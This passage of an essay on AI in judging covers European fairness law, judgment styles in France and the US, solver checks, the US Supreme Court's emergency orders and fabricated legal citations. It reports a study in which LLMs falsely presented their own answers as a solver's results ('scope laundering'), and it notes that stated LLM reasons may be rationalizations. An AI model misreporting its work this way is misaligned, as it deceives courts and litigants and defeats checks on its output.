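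These requirements are much weaker when a human judge signs the LLM's draft, because she is formally the tribunal. The parties might have a stronger argument under the case law on experts. In *Mantovanelli v. France* (1997), a couple whose daughter had died after hospital treatment had no effective chance to comment on a medical report before the expert finished it. The French court had asked the expert almost the same question it had to decide, in a field the judges did not know, so his report was likely to dominate their assessment. The European Court found the procedure unfair. In *Cangı and Others v. Türkiye* (2023), it found a violation because the parties had not seen material that the main experts relied on.

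An LLM that drafts a ruling, like an expert, addresses the question the court itself must decide. By the same reasoning, the parties should see the draft and the instructions used to produce it in time to respond. Governments would reply that the software is more like a law clerk, whose memos the parties do not see. The comparison with an expert seems better where the judge could not have produced the analysis herself or had no time to check it.

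### The Council of Europe's position on AI in judging

The Council of Europe's European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ) addressed AI drafting in December 2025 in its *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025). Under the guidelines, courts should not delegate decisions, legal reasoning or the assessment of evidence to generative AI, and states should prohibit fully automated judicial decisions. Parties have the right to know which parts of a ruling AI helped to produce, a right that litigants in Los Angeles do not have. Judges need not justify departing from an AI's suggestion, whereas Nevada plans to investigate such disagreements. CEPEJ also advises against designing generative AI to be as persuasive as possible.

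The guidelines ask for more faithfulness than the Article 6 case law does. They call for systems that disclose their internal inference process and avoid "superficial compliance simulations that mask their real logic", and they advise courts to use only interpretable models. A strict reading would exclude today's LLMs, since nobody can extract a complete account of how one reached a result. Yet the guidelines let LLMs propose drafts in highly standardized procedures, provided that a human analyses the case and approves the text. The guidelines are advisory, so a litigant can't enforce them, though the Strasbourg judges could cite them when interpreting Article 6.

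Courts are nevertheless adopting AI tools. CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026) counts 51 tools added to its database in 2025, 33 of which support decisions. One Bulgarian system drafts judicial acts from case law that judges have selected. CEPEJ had received no reports of fully automated decisions without human supervision, but it found that states have no systematic way to measure how the tools affect judging.

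CEPEJ says that checking laws against a constitution or a treaty takes more judgment about values than AI can now supply. It also says humans should keep the task even if AI becomes capable of it, because the task affects how citizens have chosen to govern themselves. This second objection would apply to Forethought's permanent interpreter of a founding text even if every reason it published were faithful.

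## Short syllogistic and long discursive judgments

Article 6 sets a minimum for how much courts must explain, but each country chooses the form. Until 2019 the Cour de cassation, France's highest court for civil and criminal cases, wrote each judgment as a single sentence, usually less than a page long. Appeal judges in the United States and England write essays in which they discuss earlier cases and argue about consequences. Readers can check different things in each form, and an AI adjudicator could produce either on request.

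### One question in three courts

Between 1989 and 1995, courts in New York, Germany and France each considered how to compensate a victim whose brain injury may have left her unable to feel her loss.

In the French case, a car hit a cyclist, Annick X, and left her in a vegetative state. An appeal court in Rouen refused her damages for personal injury because an expert had found that she could feel neither pain nor frustration at what she was missing. On 22 February 1995 the Cour de cassation overturned that ruling. *Anticipating Three Models of Judicial Control, Debate and Legitimacy* (Lasser, 2003) translates the judgment in full. It opens with the rule, from Article 1382 of the Civil Code, that whoever commits a tort (a civil wrong) must make good all the damage he caused. It then sets out the facts and the Rouen court's reasoning. The judges conclude that the Rouen court broke the rule,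 because a vegetative state "does not exclude any type of indemnification", and send the case to an appeal court in Paris.

Lawyers call this form syllogistic because it resembles a syllogism, an argument that draws a conclusion from a general rule and a particular fact. The judges cited no earlier case, discussed no policy and published no dissent. Yet the rule did not decide the case, because the Rouen judges could accept that the driver had to compensate for all the damage and still think that someone who feels nothing has not suffered this kind of damage. The Cour de cassation did not explain its decision on that point.

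The New York Court of Appeals had reached the opposite result in *McDougald v. Garber* (1989). Emma McDougald, aged 31, suffered severe brain damage from a lack of oxygen during a Caesarean section, and the parties disputed whether she had any awareness. The trial judge told the jury that it could compensate her for lost enjoyment of life even if she was unaware. The Court of Appeals voted five to two to order a new trial on those damages.

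Chief Judge Wachtler wrote that money cannot restore such a loss. The law accepts the fiction that it can because the victim may find some solace in the award. A victim with no awareness finds none, so making the doctors pay would only punish them. He conceded the paradox that a doctor who does more damage to a patient's brain may pay less, but replied that matching the payment to the harm belongs to criminal law. He cited American and Australian cases, and required "some level of awareness" because a finer test would only make juries speculate.

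Judge Titone, dissenting, compared the loss to that of an eye or a limb, which is gone whether or not the victim knows it. He also criticized the majority's test because a barely aware victim would pass it but might take no more comfort from the money than a victim with no awareness.

German judgments fall between these two styles. German judges reason step by step from the code, much as the French did, but they also discuss earlier cases and legal scholarship. The Federal Court of Justice could therefore say openly in October 1992 that it was abandoning one of its own rules, and explain why. Under that rule, a victim whose brain damage had destroyed her ability to feel was to receive only a symbolic sum. German courts other than the constitutional courts publish no dissents.

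The EU's Court of Justice also issues a single judgment without dissents. Lasser places its style between the French and the American because it argues openly from the purposes of EU law and publishes the opinion of an advocate general. The advocate general is a member of the court who recommends a result before the judges decide, though the court can now decide a case without an opinion if it raises no new point of law. The opinion shows which arguments the judges had before them but not which ones persuaded them.

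### Why France changed its judgments

French judges discussed what their one-sentence judgments left out. Lasser found that in every case a reporting judge and an advocate general wrote frankly to their colleagues about earlier rulings, fairness and social needs. The court published only a handful of these papers each year, usually after heavy editing. Outsiders relied on notes by law professors, which journals printed beside the judgments. In his note on Annick X's case, Yves Chartier wrote that the judges had taken an ethical position that protects the weak, and had brought their chamber into line with the court's criminal chamber. If he was right, the judgment her family received left out the reasons that decided the case.

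Lasser does not accuse the judges of bad faith. He argues that the French trusted them because a state school trains them and superiors appraise them throughout their careers, so the judges had little need to persuade anyone through the judgment itself. Komárek (2009), in *Questioning Judicial Deliberations*, argues that the system's legitimacy depended far more on how the court interacted with the legislature, which can change the law when it dislikes a ruling. An AI adjudicator that wrote in the old French style would have no such judicial career. A legislature could still correct its rulings on benefits, but perhaps not those of an AI that permanently interpreted a founding text.

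Some of the criticism came from inside the court. In 1974 Adolphe Touffait, who headed its advocates general, and the law professor André Tunc published an article calling for more explicit reasons in judicial decisions, especially those of the Cour de cassation. Four decades later Christian Atias, quoted by Bouix, still complained that the court's reasons suffered from a kind of anaemia. There had been some progress by then. In a bulletin, the Cour de cassation (2009) explained that databases now allowed it to open up the reporting judges' and advocates general's papers in the cases it selected for official publication.

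Since 1 October 2019, judges have written their judgments in ordinary sentences and numbered paragraphs, divided into the facts and procedure, the examination of the appeal, and the result. Bertrand Louvel, the court's president when it adopted the reform, described the old style in *Evoluer dans le mode de rédaction des arrêts* as accessible only to initiates. According to Matet (2022), in *Motivation des arrêts*, abandoning the two-hundred-year-old practice of writing each judgment as a single sentence met the most resistance at first.

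The court gives fuller reasons, which it calls "enriched", when it changes its position or wants to keep the case law consistent (Matet 2024). It receives about 18,000 civil and 8,000 criminal appeals a year, too many for its judges to write a long judgment in each. They could do so with an LLM, but someone would still have to read the judgments.

### What a reader can check

An argument is valid if its conclusion must be true whenever its premises are. The French ruling passes this test once a reader supplies the missing premise:

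1. Whoever commits a tort must make good all the damage.
2. Losing the enjoyment of life is damage, even to someone who cannot feel the loss.
3. The driver must therefore pay for Annick X's loss.

The New York majority's position is equally valid:

1. Damages may compensate only a loss for which money can give the victim some solace.
2. Money gives no solace to someone who is aware of nothing.
3. Such a victim therefore gets nothing for the lost enjoyment of her life.

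Both judgments would pass a check for logical validity. The courts disagreed about what damages are for, and the French form of judgment let the judges settle that question without discussing it.

Titone could show that the awareness test didn't fit the New York majority's theory of solace because the majority had published that theory. A French critic in 1995 had no published theory to test. The Cour de cassation has since considered the case for dissents, and separate opinions are one of the two subjects of its *Renforcer la confiance dans le processus de décision* (2025). A court that uses AI could easily have a second model write a dissent, which might help a reader find the weakest premise. But Titone dissented because he had studied the case and was unconvinced, whereas a model told to disagree will do so in every case.

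The drawback of a long opinion is that it gives the writer more room to persuade. Wachtler's admission of the paradox makes his opinion look candid, and it may well be. But an LLM can put such an admission into every opinion, along with a respectful account of the losing side and a dozen precedents, even if none of it affected the outcome. Readers also can't easily tell which arguments the result depends on, so if three of five turn out to be wrong, the writer can still rely on the other two.

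Human judges have reasons to keep opinions short. In 2018 China's Supreme People's Court told judges to explain their decisions more fully. China Justice Observer, a website about Chinese courts, reported that many judges had written as little as possible, partly because longer reasons make mistakes easier to find. But longer reasons expose mistakes only if someone reads them. An LLM can write a 10,000-word opinion in minutes. At 250 words a minute, the losing party needs 40 minutes to read it, and an official reviewing a thousand such opinions needs about 670 hours, or four months of full-time work. An agency that issues opinions this long could hide its mistakes without intending to.

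### Software that checks legal steps

An AI adjudicator could instead set out its premises and inferences in a form that other software can check. Long before LLMs, researchers encoded statutes as rules for a computer to apply. *Hybrid AI for Explainable and Accurate Conversational Agents in eGovernment* (2026) says these systems are perfectly consistent and leave a record that people can audit, but that encoding takes immense effort and the systems fail on cases nobody foresaw. *Closing the Loop* (Heydari and Leowald, 2026) proposes having an LLM do the encoding and a small separate program check the result.

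The short syllogistic style works well for calculating German deadlines. Suppose a tenant receives a letter on Saturday 31 January 2026 and has one month to object. The day of receipt doesn't count. The period would end on 31 February, but that date doesn't exist, so it ends on the last day of the month, Saturday 28 February. A deadline that falls on a weekend moves to the next working day, so the tenant has until Monday 2 March.

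Heydari and Leowald would write such rules in an extension of Catala, a programming language for statutes. Each rule has a condition, a default result and a list of exceptions. If exactly one exception applies, the program uses it. If two apply, the program reports a conflict, which may mean that the statute is ambiguous. If none applies, the program uses the default when the rule's condition holds and reports a gap when it doesn't. The checker can also prove general properties with a solver, a program that searches for values that would make a set of logical statements true. To prove that no deadline falls before the event that started it, the checker uses the solver to search for a case in which one does. If the solver establishes that no such case exists, the property holds for every input.

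When a program like this computes the deadline, its record lists the steps that produced the result, so the reasons it gives for the calculation are faithful. The program could still encode the wrong rule, and Heydari and Leowald acknowledge that their checker cannot rule this out. They have not yet compared their design with other legal AI.

*Know Your Limits* (Wang, Wong-Toropainen and colleagues, 2026) tested a simpler combination of LLMs and a solver on clauses from real confidentiality agreements. Five LLMs had to decide whether a statement *H* followed from a clause *P*, contradicted it, or was "neutral", meaning neither. *H* follows from *P* if *P* and not-*H* cannot both be true, and contradicts *P* if *P* and *H* cannot both be true. For example, one clause lets the recipient use information only for the purpose for which the other party disclosed it. It doesn't follow that the recipient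 may use it only for purposes stated in the agreement, because the agreement might not state the purpose of the disclosure.

The most accurate model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, was right 63% of the time when it answered directly. It reached 83% when it translated the text into logic and then judged the result itself, and 75% when the solver judged its translation. But all five models sometimes presented a definite answer as the solver's when the solver, once run, returned "neutral". Wang and colleagues call this "scope laundering", and its rate ranged from 15.3% to 52.5%. Excluding code that didn't run, the worst model's rate was 28.6%. These answers are rationalizations in logical notation. A court could prevent them by running the solver itself.

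Translation is harder to fix. The models added premises that were not in the contracts, and the two human annotators disagreed on 19% of the examples. Newer models will probably translate better, but they cannot remove ambiguity from the text.

Wang and colleagues suggest using the solver to find the smallest set of extra assumptions that would turn "neutral" into a definite answer, and letting a lawyer decide whether to accept them. This would be useful for a judgment in the old French style. A solver given only Article 1382 and Annick X's condition would return "neutral", and the missing assumption would be that a loss counts as damage even if the victim cannot feel it. The solver would find the premise that the judges had left undefended, but it could not determine whether that premise was right.

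The solver also takes the facts as given. *A Neuro-Symbolic Framework for Accountability in Public-Sector AI* (2025) found no existing system of this kind designed to check the explanations agencies send to applicants. Such a check could still pass a refusal like Kémy Adé's, because the invented duties might well have made her ineligible if they had been real.

It also matters which part of the output people see. *Towards Trustworthy Legal AI through LLM Agents and Formal Reasoning* (2025) describes a system in which LLMs acting for the prosecution and the defence select facts and statutes, a solver checks them, and another LLM writes the judgment. Users see the judgment but not the solver's output. This reverses the practice of the old French court, which published the syllogism and kept the discussion private. Auditors can examine the solver's justifications, but a defendant who wants to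 appeal also needs them.

### Open-ended standards

Heydari and Leowald promise less where the law calls for judgment. Their example is the US Congress's power to regulate interstate commerce. To decide whether an activity affects that commerce enough for Congress to regulate it, courts consider factors such as whether the activity is economic. In their design, an LLM marks each of five factors as supporting, opposing or neutral, and adds a written justification. The checker confirms that the LLM has addressed all five in the right order. An LLM can pass this test, like Article 6's, by writing something plausible under each heading.

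The checker would also treat a contested reading of the law as settled. It would reject any analysis that relies on the other factors to uphold a regulation of non-economic activity, but in *Morrison* (2000) the Supreme Court declined to adopt a categorical rule against adding up the effects of such activity. Here a programmer has written the reading into the software, whereas a judge who adopted it in a discursive opinion would have to defend it.

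Heydari and Leowald reply that precedent gradually settles open-ended words. Suppose a park bans vehicles, and a court holds that a moped is a vehicle because it is fast enough to endanger pedestrians, even though people ride it for fun. A later court must then hold that a motor scooter posing the same danger is also a vehicle. But a settled answer can be wrong, as one of their own examples shows. A US appeals court held that a dredge was not a vessel because it had earlier held that a similar platform was not one, and in 2005 the Supreme Court reversed. A checker that followed the earlier case would have certified the wrong answer.

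Linna and Linna (2025), in *Challenges for Generative AI in Legal Reasoning*, are more doubtful about formal methods and recommend starting with simple cases. They argue that legislators choose words such as "reasonable" and "fair" to leave courts discretion, and that nobody can break these words down into well-defined factors. Founding texts are also full of such words. If an AI had to decide whether a search was "unreasonable" under the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution, a checker could confirm that the AI had considered the privacy of the home and the urgency of the search, but not that it had weighed them correctly.

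## Orders issued without reasons

The old Cour de cassation's one-sentence judgments stated a rule and a result that, at least on paper, followed from it. American courts, by contrast, decide many cases by summary order, which gives an outcome with little or no reasoning. Since 2025 the Supreme Court has also expected lower courts to take guidance from some of its summary orders, so judges have to infer the justices' reasoning.

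### Denials of review and one-line affirmances

The Supreme Court receives roughly 4,000 petitions for review a year, hears argument in about 60 cases and denies nearly all the rest in one line each. A denial leaves the lower court's ruling in place but is not a ruling on whether it was right. The losing party normally has the lower court's reasons already, so she is little harmed when the Supreme Court gives none.

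Federal appeal courts can't choose their cases, so they save time on opinions. *Judicial Triage* (2005) describes how they sort appeals into tracks and give only some full treatment. The Federal Circuit, which hears patent appeals, often upholds a decision with the single word "Affirmed". In *Downright Indifference*, McAlister (2020) found that nearly 90% of the appeal courts' decisions were "unpublished", meaning they set no binding precedent, and that many were perfunctory. She also found that the courts' growing reliance on unpublished decisions did not correlate with caseload, which weakens the usual justification that the courts have too many cases.

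The Supreme Court has also affirmed some appeals without an opinion. In *Mandel v. Bradley* (1977), it held that lower courts must follow the result of such an affirmance on the precise questions it decided, but must not assume that the justices adopted the reasoning of the court they affirmed.

### How the emergency docket works

An emergency application asks the Supreme Court to act before the ordinary appeal is over. In *Trump v. Boyle* (2025), a trial judge in Maryland ordered the government to let three members of the Consumer Product Safety Commission return to work after President Trump had dismissed them. The government asked an appeal court to suspend, or "stay", the order during the appeal, but the court refused. Each justice handles applications from one or more regions, so the government then applied to Chief Justice Roberts, whose region includes Maryland.

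A single justice can deny an application, pause matters for a few days, ask the other side to respond, or refer the application to the full Court. SCOTUSblog's docket for *Trump v. Boyle* (2025) shows that the commissioners responded on 11 July and the government replied on 14 July. On 23 July Roberts referred the application to the full Court, which granted the stay the same day. A stay needs five votes, and the justices rarely hear argument first or have to reveal how they voted.

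When deciding whether to grant a stay, the Justices are supposed to weigh four factors: whether the applicant will probably win in the end, whether it will suffer irreparable harm without a stay, how much a stay would hurt others, and the public interest. A stay usually lasts until the Court declines to hear the case or rules on it. That can take more than a year, by which time a deported person may be out of reach.

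William Baude, a law professor at the University of Chicago, coined the name "shadow docket" in *Foreword* (2015) for everything the U.S. Supreme Court does outside its argued cases. He complained that some orders needed more explanation, and that nobody could tell how the Court chose which rulings to reverse without argument. The name spread as the orders began to settle national policy. In 2016 the Court suspended President Obama's Clean Power Plan. In September 2021 it refused, in one paragraph, to block a Texas law that banned abortion from about the sixth week of pregnancy. Justice Kagan used Baude's phrase in her dissent and said such decisions were becoming "more unreasoned, inconsistent, and impossible to defend". The Senate held a hearing, and Justice Alito complained in a speech that September that the name made the Court's ordinary work sound sinister.

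### The numbers since 2022

Stephen Vladeck, a Georgetown law professor and the docket's best-known critic, counts the full Court's rulings each year. His *Closing the Book on OT2024* (2025) reports 66 to 76 a term from 2019 to 2023. The number then rose sharply, and his *Closing the Book on OT2025* (2026) shows only a slight fall last year.

| Term (October to October) | Full-Court rulings | Applications granted | Share granted |
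|---|---|---|---|
| 2022–23 | 76 | 8 | 10.5% |
| 2023–24 | 122 | 15 | 12.3% |
| 2024–25 | 140 | 31 | 22.1% |
| 2025–26 | 133 | 21 | 15.8% |

The Trump administration filed 23 of the 31 applications that succeeded in 2024–25. ProPublica counted 63 emergency orders that term, excluding executions and procedural requests, and 56 signed decisions in argued cases. Emergency orders had not outnumbered argued cases in any earlier term it studied, going back to 2003. ProPublica could find a public record for only 17% of the justices' votes.

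The number of rulings without a majority explanation depends on what counts as an explanation. The Court usually denies an application in one sentence, so most of the 112 rulings in 2025–26 that granted nothing probably gave no reasons. Grants are harder to classify because some contain several sentences that explain nothing. Taraleigh Davis, who has gathered every application since 2000, reported on SCOTUSblog that explanations have become more common over time.

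In 2026 the Court seemed to be moving further toward orders without reasons. *Introducing "The Court We Need"* (Vladeck, 2026) recounts that on 25 September the Court gave seven pages of reasons for letting the government link Social Security records to a database that states can use to look for non-citizens on voter rolls. Four days later it let the government resume deporting people to countries other than their own without a chance to object, though two lower courts had thought the law required one. It gave no reasons for that order, or for its order the next day clearing the way for Tennessee to execute Christa Pike. Earlier in September it had blocked Missouri's new congressional map with no opinion and no record of the votes, according to ProPublica's *The New Supreme Court*.

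### What lower courts had to infer

In *Boyle* the Court told lower courts that interim orders like these do not settle the merits but "inform how a court should exercise its equitable discretion in like cases". It said that *Trump v. Wilcox* (2025), which had let the president keep two other dismissed officials out of office, "squarely controlled" the new case. The next day the government's top advocate used the phrase "squarely control" in its application over the NIH grants, according to *Trump administration urges Supreme Court to pause order requiring payment of grants* (Howe, 2025).

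That application led to the August 2025 order in *NIH v. American Public Health Association*. Justice Gorsuch, joined by Kavanaugh, wrote that judges are "never free to defy" the Court's decisions. He thought the reasoning in an April 2025 interim order about teacher-training grants was clear and bound the trial judge. Yet four justices would have suspended the trial judge's whole ruling, four would have suspended none of it, and SCOTUSblog's *National Institutes of Health v. American Public Health Association* (2025) page records Justice Barrett alone in between. The trial judge, William Young, later apologized from the bench and said he had not understood interim orders to be precedents.

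*Wilcox* and the April order at least contained some reasoning. In October 2025 the Court let the government end protection from deportation for Venezuelan migrants, saying that "the same result that we reached in May" was appropriate, but it had given no reasons in May.

The Social Security case shows how much trouble a missing reason can cause. In June 2025 the Court let DOGE staff see Social Security records that a trial judge had barred them from seeing. It listed the four factors and said they warranted a stay. The government had argued that the plaintiffs lacked standing (a sufficient personal stake to sue), that there was no final agency action to challenge, and that the access was lawful. The Court did not say which of these three grounds it accepted.

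In January 2026 the government admitted making six material misstatements to the trial judge. That April the full Fourth Circuit, the regional appeal court, still lifted the judge's injunction because the plaintiffs could seek other remedies later. *Ideology and Shadow Docket Precedent* (Vladeck, 2026) describes how the court's judges disagreed about the stay. Judge Richardson thought that interim orders bind lower courts at the preliminary stage of similar cases. Judge Wynn, dissenting, answered that an order without reasoning reaches "no further than its result". Judge King added that the justices had relied on a record since shown to be wrong.

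Wynn has the better argument. A judge can't tell whether two cases are alike without knowing which facts mattered in the first. The Fourth Circuit's ruling that the plaintiffs had standing contradicted the justices if they thought the plaintiffs lacked it, but not if they instead thought the access was lawful. *Mandel* had dealt with a similar problem by limiting an unexplained affirmance to its result.

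### The defenders' case

Alito replies to the critics that the Court does not choose this work, since parties file applications and the justices have to answer them. In his 2021 speech he compared the Court to an emergency room, where nobody expects doctors to proceed as they would with time to plan. Kavanaugh adds that someone has to decide which rule applies while a case is pending. Litigation over a national policy can last for years, and in *Trump v. CASA* (2025) he argued that people expect the Supreme Court, and not only the lower courts, to settle the policy's status in the meantime. Judge Wilkinson, who sided with Richardson in the Fourth Circuit, similarly wrote that if lower courts are issuing chaotic rulings, a stay can restore some order until the Court is ready to decide.

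These arguments justify deciding quickly, but a court can rule quickly and still state the ground for its order. Vladeck also asks what uniform rule anyone could draw from the Social Security stay.

Kavanaugh gave a better argument for silence in *Labrador v. Poe* (2024). A stay rests on a prediction that the justices make within days, on limited briefing. If they put it in writing, lower courts may treat it as the final answer and stop examining the question themselves. Kavanaugh called this a "lock-in effect". The worry is reasonable, but it supports Wynn's rule, because a Court that isn't ready to commit to a reason can hardly ask lower courts to apply it in the next case.

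### Reasons not to give reasons

In *When Judges Have Reasons Not to Give Reasons* (2015), the legal scholar Mathilde Cohen argued that giving reasons can conflict with efficiency, sincerity and guidance. Judges with too many cases have to limit how much they write. The members of a panel may agree on a result but not on why, so an opinion they can all sign may state reasons that some of them don't hold. And because later courts look to a judge's reasons for guidance, a judge who explains too much too early can settle questions that she has not thought through.

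Lack of time is an AI adjudicator's weakest excuse for not giving reasons. An LLM could write a paragraph on each of 4,000 petitions in an afternoon. A justice who spent five minutes checking each paragraph would still need about eight weeks, which is a reason to keep the paragraphs short but not to omit them.

When a court runs several copies of a model to guard against erratic answers, the copies can agree on a result but disagree on the reasons. Suppose nine copies decide the Social Security application. Two would grant the stay for lack of standing, two because there was no final agency action, and two because the access was lawful, while three would refuse it. The stay wins by six votes to three, yet each ground loses by seven to two. An opinion that named any one ground would misreport the decision. Nine human judges can divide in the same way, and juries avoid this problem by giving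 no reasons, which *Taxquet* allows. The copies don't have to placate colleagues or negotiate drafts, so the court can publish the tally. Lower courts would then know that no ground had a majority.

Premature commitment to one reading of a statute is a more serious worry, and AI may make it worse. If every tribunal in a country used the same model, a hasty reading could decide thousands of cases in a day, with no independent judge to try a different one. Withholding reasons would make the mistake harder to find without preventing it, because the model would probably read the statute the same way each time whether or not it published its reading.

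A court could instead publish the AI's reasons as provisional, then have a copy of the AI that has never seen them decide the full case. Human judges can't do this because they remember what they wrote in an emergency. The copy might still repeat an error in the first reasons, since it had the same training. If the AI were the permanent interpreter of a founding text, there would be no higher authority to notice the error.

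The argument that an order without reasons at least misleads nobody is especially strong for LLMs, whose stated reasons may be rationalizations. Cohen, after studying French immigration courts, concluded that giving reasons can rarely guarantee any particular benefit. But people still draw conclusions from an order without reasons. On 2 November 2026, the eve of the midterm elections, the Court took 6 hours and 24 minutes to refuse, in one sentence, to stop California counting certain postal ballots. The election-law scholar Edward Foley said in *Trump's winning streak in election cases ends* that the Court had not even asked California to respond, which showed how weak the application was. He may be right, but a fast refusal from an LLM would not be evidence of a weak application, because an LLM is always fast. Even a rationalization also gives the losing party something to test. If the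 justices had relied on one of the statements that the government later withdrew, and had said so, the plaintiffs could have gone back to court with the correction.

### A minimum statement

An AI adjudicator could reasonably issue some orders without reasons. For example, the Supreme Court's *Order List* (2026) for 9 November excuses several parties from printing an appendix, which needs no explanation. A tribunal could also decline a further appeal in one line if a lower one had already answered the same arguments, but it should check that this has happened. In *City of Baltimore v. Texas*, Vladeck reports that three cities tried to defend an immigration rule that a trial judge had struck down on the day Texas sued. The appeal court turned them away without a written opinion, and the Supreme Court did so in one sentence in October 2026. An AI adjudicator has no good excuse for omitting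 reasons when its order overturns a reasoned decision or changes someone's legal position.

The statement need not be long. On 9 November 2026 the Court let the government resume building a border wall in the Big Bend region of Texas, and Freedom Bunker's *No Such Thing* (2026) quotes its main reasons. The Court said the trial judge probably had no power to hear the case, because the law allows only constitutional challenges and the plaintiffs were really complaining that the government had exceeded a statute. It also thought that the cost of delay, nearly half a million dollars a day that the government could not recover, outweighed the harm to scenery and wildlife. A judge hearing the next border-wall case would know to ask first whether the plaintiffs were making a constitutional claim.

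An AI adjudicator should name the ground, the facts and harms it relied on, and what it has left undecided. It should also give the tally if several copies voted, and say whether a person reviewed the order. For the Social Security stay, this might read:

> We grant the stay because the plaintiffs probably lack standing (six of nine copies). We rely on the agency's account of who can see the records, and the trial judge may reconsider if that account proves wrong. We do not decide whether the access is lawful. No person has reviewed this order.

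The Fourth Circuit would then have known that its ruling on standing departed from the stay, and that the government's corrections might justify the departure.

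## Fabricated citations and the checking of cited authority

A court that states the ground for its order usually cites an authority for it, such as a statute or an earlier case. A citation points to a document outside the ruling, so a reader can check it without knowing how the court reached its decision. LLMs have also made their most notorious legal writing errors in citations.

### Why models invent cases

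Citations have a rigid form. An American one gives two names, a volume number, an abbreviation for a series of law reports, a page, a court and a year. An LLM trained on millions of citations reproduces this form. It also gets the details of famous cases right, because they recur thousands of times in its training text. But an ordinary appeal from 2018 may occur there only a few times, or never. Where a lawyer would cite a case, the model still fills in the form with probable names and numbers, even if they don't match a real case. It can't look the case up unless someone has connected it to a database. Users make the problem worse when they ask for a case that supports their argument and none exists. An invented citation is commonly called a hallucination.

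Legal research tools try to prevent fabricated citations with retrieval-augmented generation, in which software first searches a collection of legal documents and gives the model the passages it finds. De Martim (2026) argues in *Beyond Probabilistic Similarity* that this has changed the errors more than it has removed them. The tools tend to cite real documents that are out of date or taken out of context, instead of inventing cases. The search typically ranks passages by how close their meaning is to the question, so a repealed statute can rank as high as the one that replaced it.

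A citation can fail in four ways. The case may not exist. It may exist but not contain the words quoted from it. It may be real and correctly quoted but not support the point. Or it may have supported the point until a later court or legislature changed the law. For example, an AI might cite *Chevron* (1984) for the rule that judges defer to agencies on unclear statutes, even though the Supreme Court abandoned that rule in *Loper Bright*.

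Legal Reader's *AI “Hallucinations” Are Now Showing Up in Court Filings* reports that the company LawDistrict analysed 3,609 errors and classed 53% as fabricated citations, 26% as misrepresentations of real cases and 20% as false quotations. That leaves about 1% for everything else, including reliance on outdated law. Perhaps the tools rarely cite outdated law, but it is also much harder to notice than an invented case. Anyone can search for a case and find that it doesn't exist, but an opponent has to know the field to see that a real case is no longer good law.

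### Fabricated authorities in court filings

The problem became famous with *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), in which two New York lawyers used ChatGPT to oppose an airline's motion to dismiss an injury claim and cited at least six decisions that did not exist. When the judge and the airline's lawyers questioned these, the two lawyers stood by them and filed supposed copies, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000 and made them write to each judge whose name appeared on a fake opinion.

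England's leading decision, *Ayinde* (2025), dealt with two cases together. In one, a barrister acting for a homeless man against Haringey council had cited five invented cases. In the other, a claim for about £89 million against a Qatari bank, 18 of 45 cited authorities did not exist, and the solicitor had relied on his client's research. The High Court referred the lawyers to their regulators and warned that others could face contempt proceedings. By 28 October 2026, the barrister Matthew Lee had counted 100 confirmed and suspected cases in Britain (*100 UK AI Hallucination Cases & Fake Citations Tracker*, 2026).

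The main international record is Damien Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases*, a public database of decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on AI-invented material. It also includes some decisions where AI use was alleged but not confirmed. The database held 149 cases in June 2025 and 690 that December, according to eDiscovery Today's *AI Hallucinations Cases Are Not Slowing Down, They’re Speeding Up…A Lot* (2025). By 23 November 2026 it held 2,334, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026).

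The number of new cases per quarter may have peaked. Charlotin logged 462 in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second, 376 in the third and 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better models and tools, and thinks that hallucinations were never a major problem. The latest figures will probably rise a little, though, because he is still adding earlier decisions. Vaquill AI (2026), a legal-data company, found 2,184 cases in the database on 10 October, so Charlotin has added 150 in the about six weeks since, and at least 33 of those must be decisions from before October. There is also no decline in a separate Canadian count cited in Droit-inc's *Jurisprudence inventée par l'IA* (2026), which lists 104 decisions on the misuse of AI in 2025 and 146 in the first nine months of 2026.

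Neither count is an error rate, because nobody knows how many filings people wrote with AI or how many false citations courts missed. Most of the American entries in October concerned people without a lawyer, but 587 involved lawyers, who have a professional duty to check their citations.

Courts have punished evasive lawyers more severely. In *Fletcher v. Experian* (2026), the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeal court, imposed a $2,500 sanction and said a more forthcoming lawyer would probably have paid less. In *Lnu v. Blanche* (2026), the Ninth Circuit suspended two lawyers from practising before it for six months. Florida changed its court rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that their authorities exist and are cited accurately, according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026). The Fifth Circuit considered and rejected a certification rule for AI.

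### False authorities in judges' own orders

These rules bind people who write to a court. In July 2025 two federal judges withdrew rulings of their own on the same day.

Judge Julien Neals of New Jersey issued an opinion in a securities case against the drug company CorMedix. Grassley (2025), the senator who chairs the Judiciary Committee, listed the faults that defence lawyers had pointed out. The opinion attributed statements to the defendants that they said they had never made, quoted words that the cited decisions didn't contain, and misstated the outcomes of some cases. Checking that the cited cases existed would not have caught any of these faults. Neals explained that a law-school intern had used ChatGPT for research without authorization, even though his chambers already prohibited its use.

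On 20 July 2025 Judge Henry Wingate of Mississippi temporarily blocked a state law against diversity programmes in schools and colleges. The Fifth Circuit later found that his order named 11 plaintiffs who had never been in the case and quoted four phrases that appear nowhere in the law (Robinson, 2026, *5th Circuit reassigns Mississippi DEI case after judge’s orders cite fabricated parties*). The court also found that it relied on declarations from four people who were absent from the record and may not exist.

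The state's lawyers objected within two days. Wingate replaced the order with a corrected version that carried the original date, and removed the first one from public view. When the state asked him to restore it, he refused and called the errors clerical. The corrected version still cited a 1974 appeal decision, *Cousins v. School Board of City of Norfolk*, that journalists could not find, according to News From The States. He then issued a longer-lasting injunction that incorporated the corrected order by reference.

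Wingate later wrote that a law clerk had used the AI tool Perplexity as a "foundational drafting assistant" and that the draft had skipped his chambers' usual levels of review, which include cite-checking software. An independent reviewer must now check each draft and print out every case it cites, according to Broadband Breakfast's *As Judges Admit AI Drafted Faulty Orders, Sen. Grassley Demands Oversight*.

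On 22 October 2026 the Fifth Circuit vacated the injunction and sent the case to a different judge. It cited both the fabrications and misreadings of Supreme Court precedent, left open whether the Mississippi law is constitutional, and imposed no sanction. A litigant can therefore expect a new judge, but only if she appeals, and here getting one took 15 months.

A false citation can also reach a ruling without anyone in the court using AI. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), a Georgia trial judge signed an order that the winning lawyer had drafted, and the appeals court set it aside because it relied on two cases that did not exist. A judge who signs an AI adjudicator's draft runs the same risk.

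### How often research tools err

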